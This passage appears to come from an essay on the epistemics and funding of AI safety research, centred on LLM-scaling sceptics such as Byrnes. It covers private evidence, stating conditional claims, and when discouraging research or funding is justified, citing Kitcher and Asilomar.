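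Byrnes can give his private reasons more weight than his colleagues can, because he knows what they are. But as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* points out, people who won't change their minds in a disagreement claim too often to have private evidence, which would mean their opponents were never really peers. In this debate, both sides can claim private evidence. Employees of AI companies have used models that nobody outside has seen, and they often can't discuss them. Each side may believe the other would change its mind if it knew more.

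Sceptics could make their private reasons easier to judge by showing them to a few trusted people who expect AGI from LLMs, and letting those people report whether the reasons changed their minds. They could also publish a list of tasks they expect LLMs to still fail at in three years, without revealing the reasons behind it.

Until then, private reasons can justify a sceptic's own choice of project, but it would be unreasonable to expect other people to give up their projects because of an argument they aren't allowed to see, and Byrnes doesn't ask them to.

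### Stating the condition

Byrnes does object to claims about AGI that rest on the unstated assumption that it will be an LLM. In his 2024 complaint, he called this condition "kinda forgotten in practice." One of his examples was guesses about how people will interact with AGI, based on the way an LLM takes in text and produces more. He sees this habit in both optimists and pessimists. He suspects, though he admits this may be too cynical, that some newcomers know how LLMs work and assume that any AI must work the same way.

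To fix such a claim, its author can put the condition back. Here is an invented example:

> The first AGI will need an enormous data centre, so governments can stop an unsafe AGI by monitoring the few companies that own such centres.

A conditional version would be:

If the first AGI is a scaled-up LLM, it will probably need an enormous data centre, so governments may be able to stop an unsafe AGI by monitoring the few companies that own such centres. If it uses a much more efficient algorithm, thousands of groups might be able to train it, and governments monitoring only those companies would miss most of them.

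The second version still supports monitoring data centres, but it also warns governments when monitoring won't be enough. The condition needs to be in the recommendation itself, because a busy official may not read the page of assumptions at the front.

Sceptics should follow the same rule. "LLM safety research is a waste of time" is true only if LLMs don't become AGI, they don't cause a catastrophe in some other way, and researchers don't learn much from them that helps with later systems. Suppose a sceptic thinks the first condition is 90% likely, the second is 80% likely if the first holds, and the third is 50% likely if the first two hold. The chance that all three hold is 36%, so the sceptic shouldn't believe the claim.

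Colleagues can state a condition in a sentence or two, and asking them to do so isn't asking them to change projects. They might still decide to change after seeing how much depends on the condition, but they would have a reason they could examine.

### Pressure on the sceptics

Sceptics say that most of the discouragement is aimed at them. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that most safety researchers consider his scenario of a sudden superintelligence extraordinarily unlikely or already disproved, and joke about anyone ever having believed it. A reader of his essay quoted Chollet's complaint that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. Chollet was talking about research to build AGI, which Byrnes would be glad to see delayed. But the same focus on LLMs could draw students and money away from research on making other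 kinds of AI safe.

Byrnes has had serious readers, though. A LessWrong moderator featured the essay on the site and said it had prompted a rethink of some strategic questions, and Greenblatt wrote a detailed reply. The claim that people dismiss work on other paradigms rests mostly on sceptics' impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

People can discourage this work without meaning to. A student who sees that nearly all the jobs, grants and supervisors are in LLM safety may conclude that the other work isn't worth doing. Such discouragement matters more when few people do that work. Suppose again that 5 researchers work on new paradigms and 95 on scaling, but the scaling scenario is nine times as likely as the other. In Kitcher's model, losing one of the 5 would lower the field's chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 for losing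 one of the 95. Even people who are fairly confident that LLMs will become AGI should therefore be careful about discouraging the few who prepare for something else.

### When discouragement is justified

Discouragement is easiest to justify when there is good evidence that a project would do more harm than good. Describing a way the project might backfire, such as by making models more capable, isn't enough, because someone could do that for almost any research. Colleagues should also be able to check the evidence.

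Biologists have discouraged their own research in this way. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. They were responding to particular safety concerns, and researchers in the field took part in the decision. A sceptic who thought a certain kind of experiment on LLMs was dangerous could propose a similar pause without opposing other work on LLM safety.

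It is also reasonable to discourage a project that would be useless even if its scenario happened, such as a safety test that a model can pass by calling everything unsafe. This objection doesn't depend on doubts about scaling, so someone who is certain that LLMs will become AGI should accept it too. An objection that would disappear if the scenario were certain is about priorities. It may be a good reason to recommend other work, but it doesn't make the project worthless.

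Funders have to choose between proposals because they can't pay for all of them. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who controls all scientific research and judges the merits of theories perfectly. A large funder has some of that power but much worse judgement. It can reasonably reject an LLM project because a neuroscience project would do more good with the same money, but it should give that as the reason. An applicant who hears that the funder has already paid for enough work of this kind may try another funder, while one who hears that the work is pointless may give it up.

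When one funder pays for most of a field, its rejections are much like vetoes. Such a funder could let several people with different views each choose some of the grants, so that one person's doubts about LLMs don't determine what the whole field studies.
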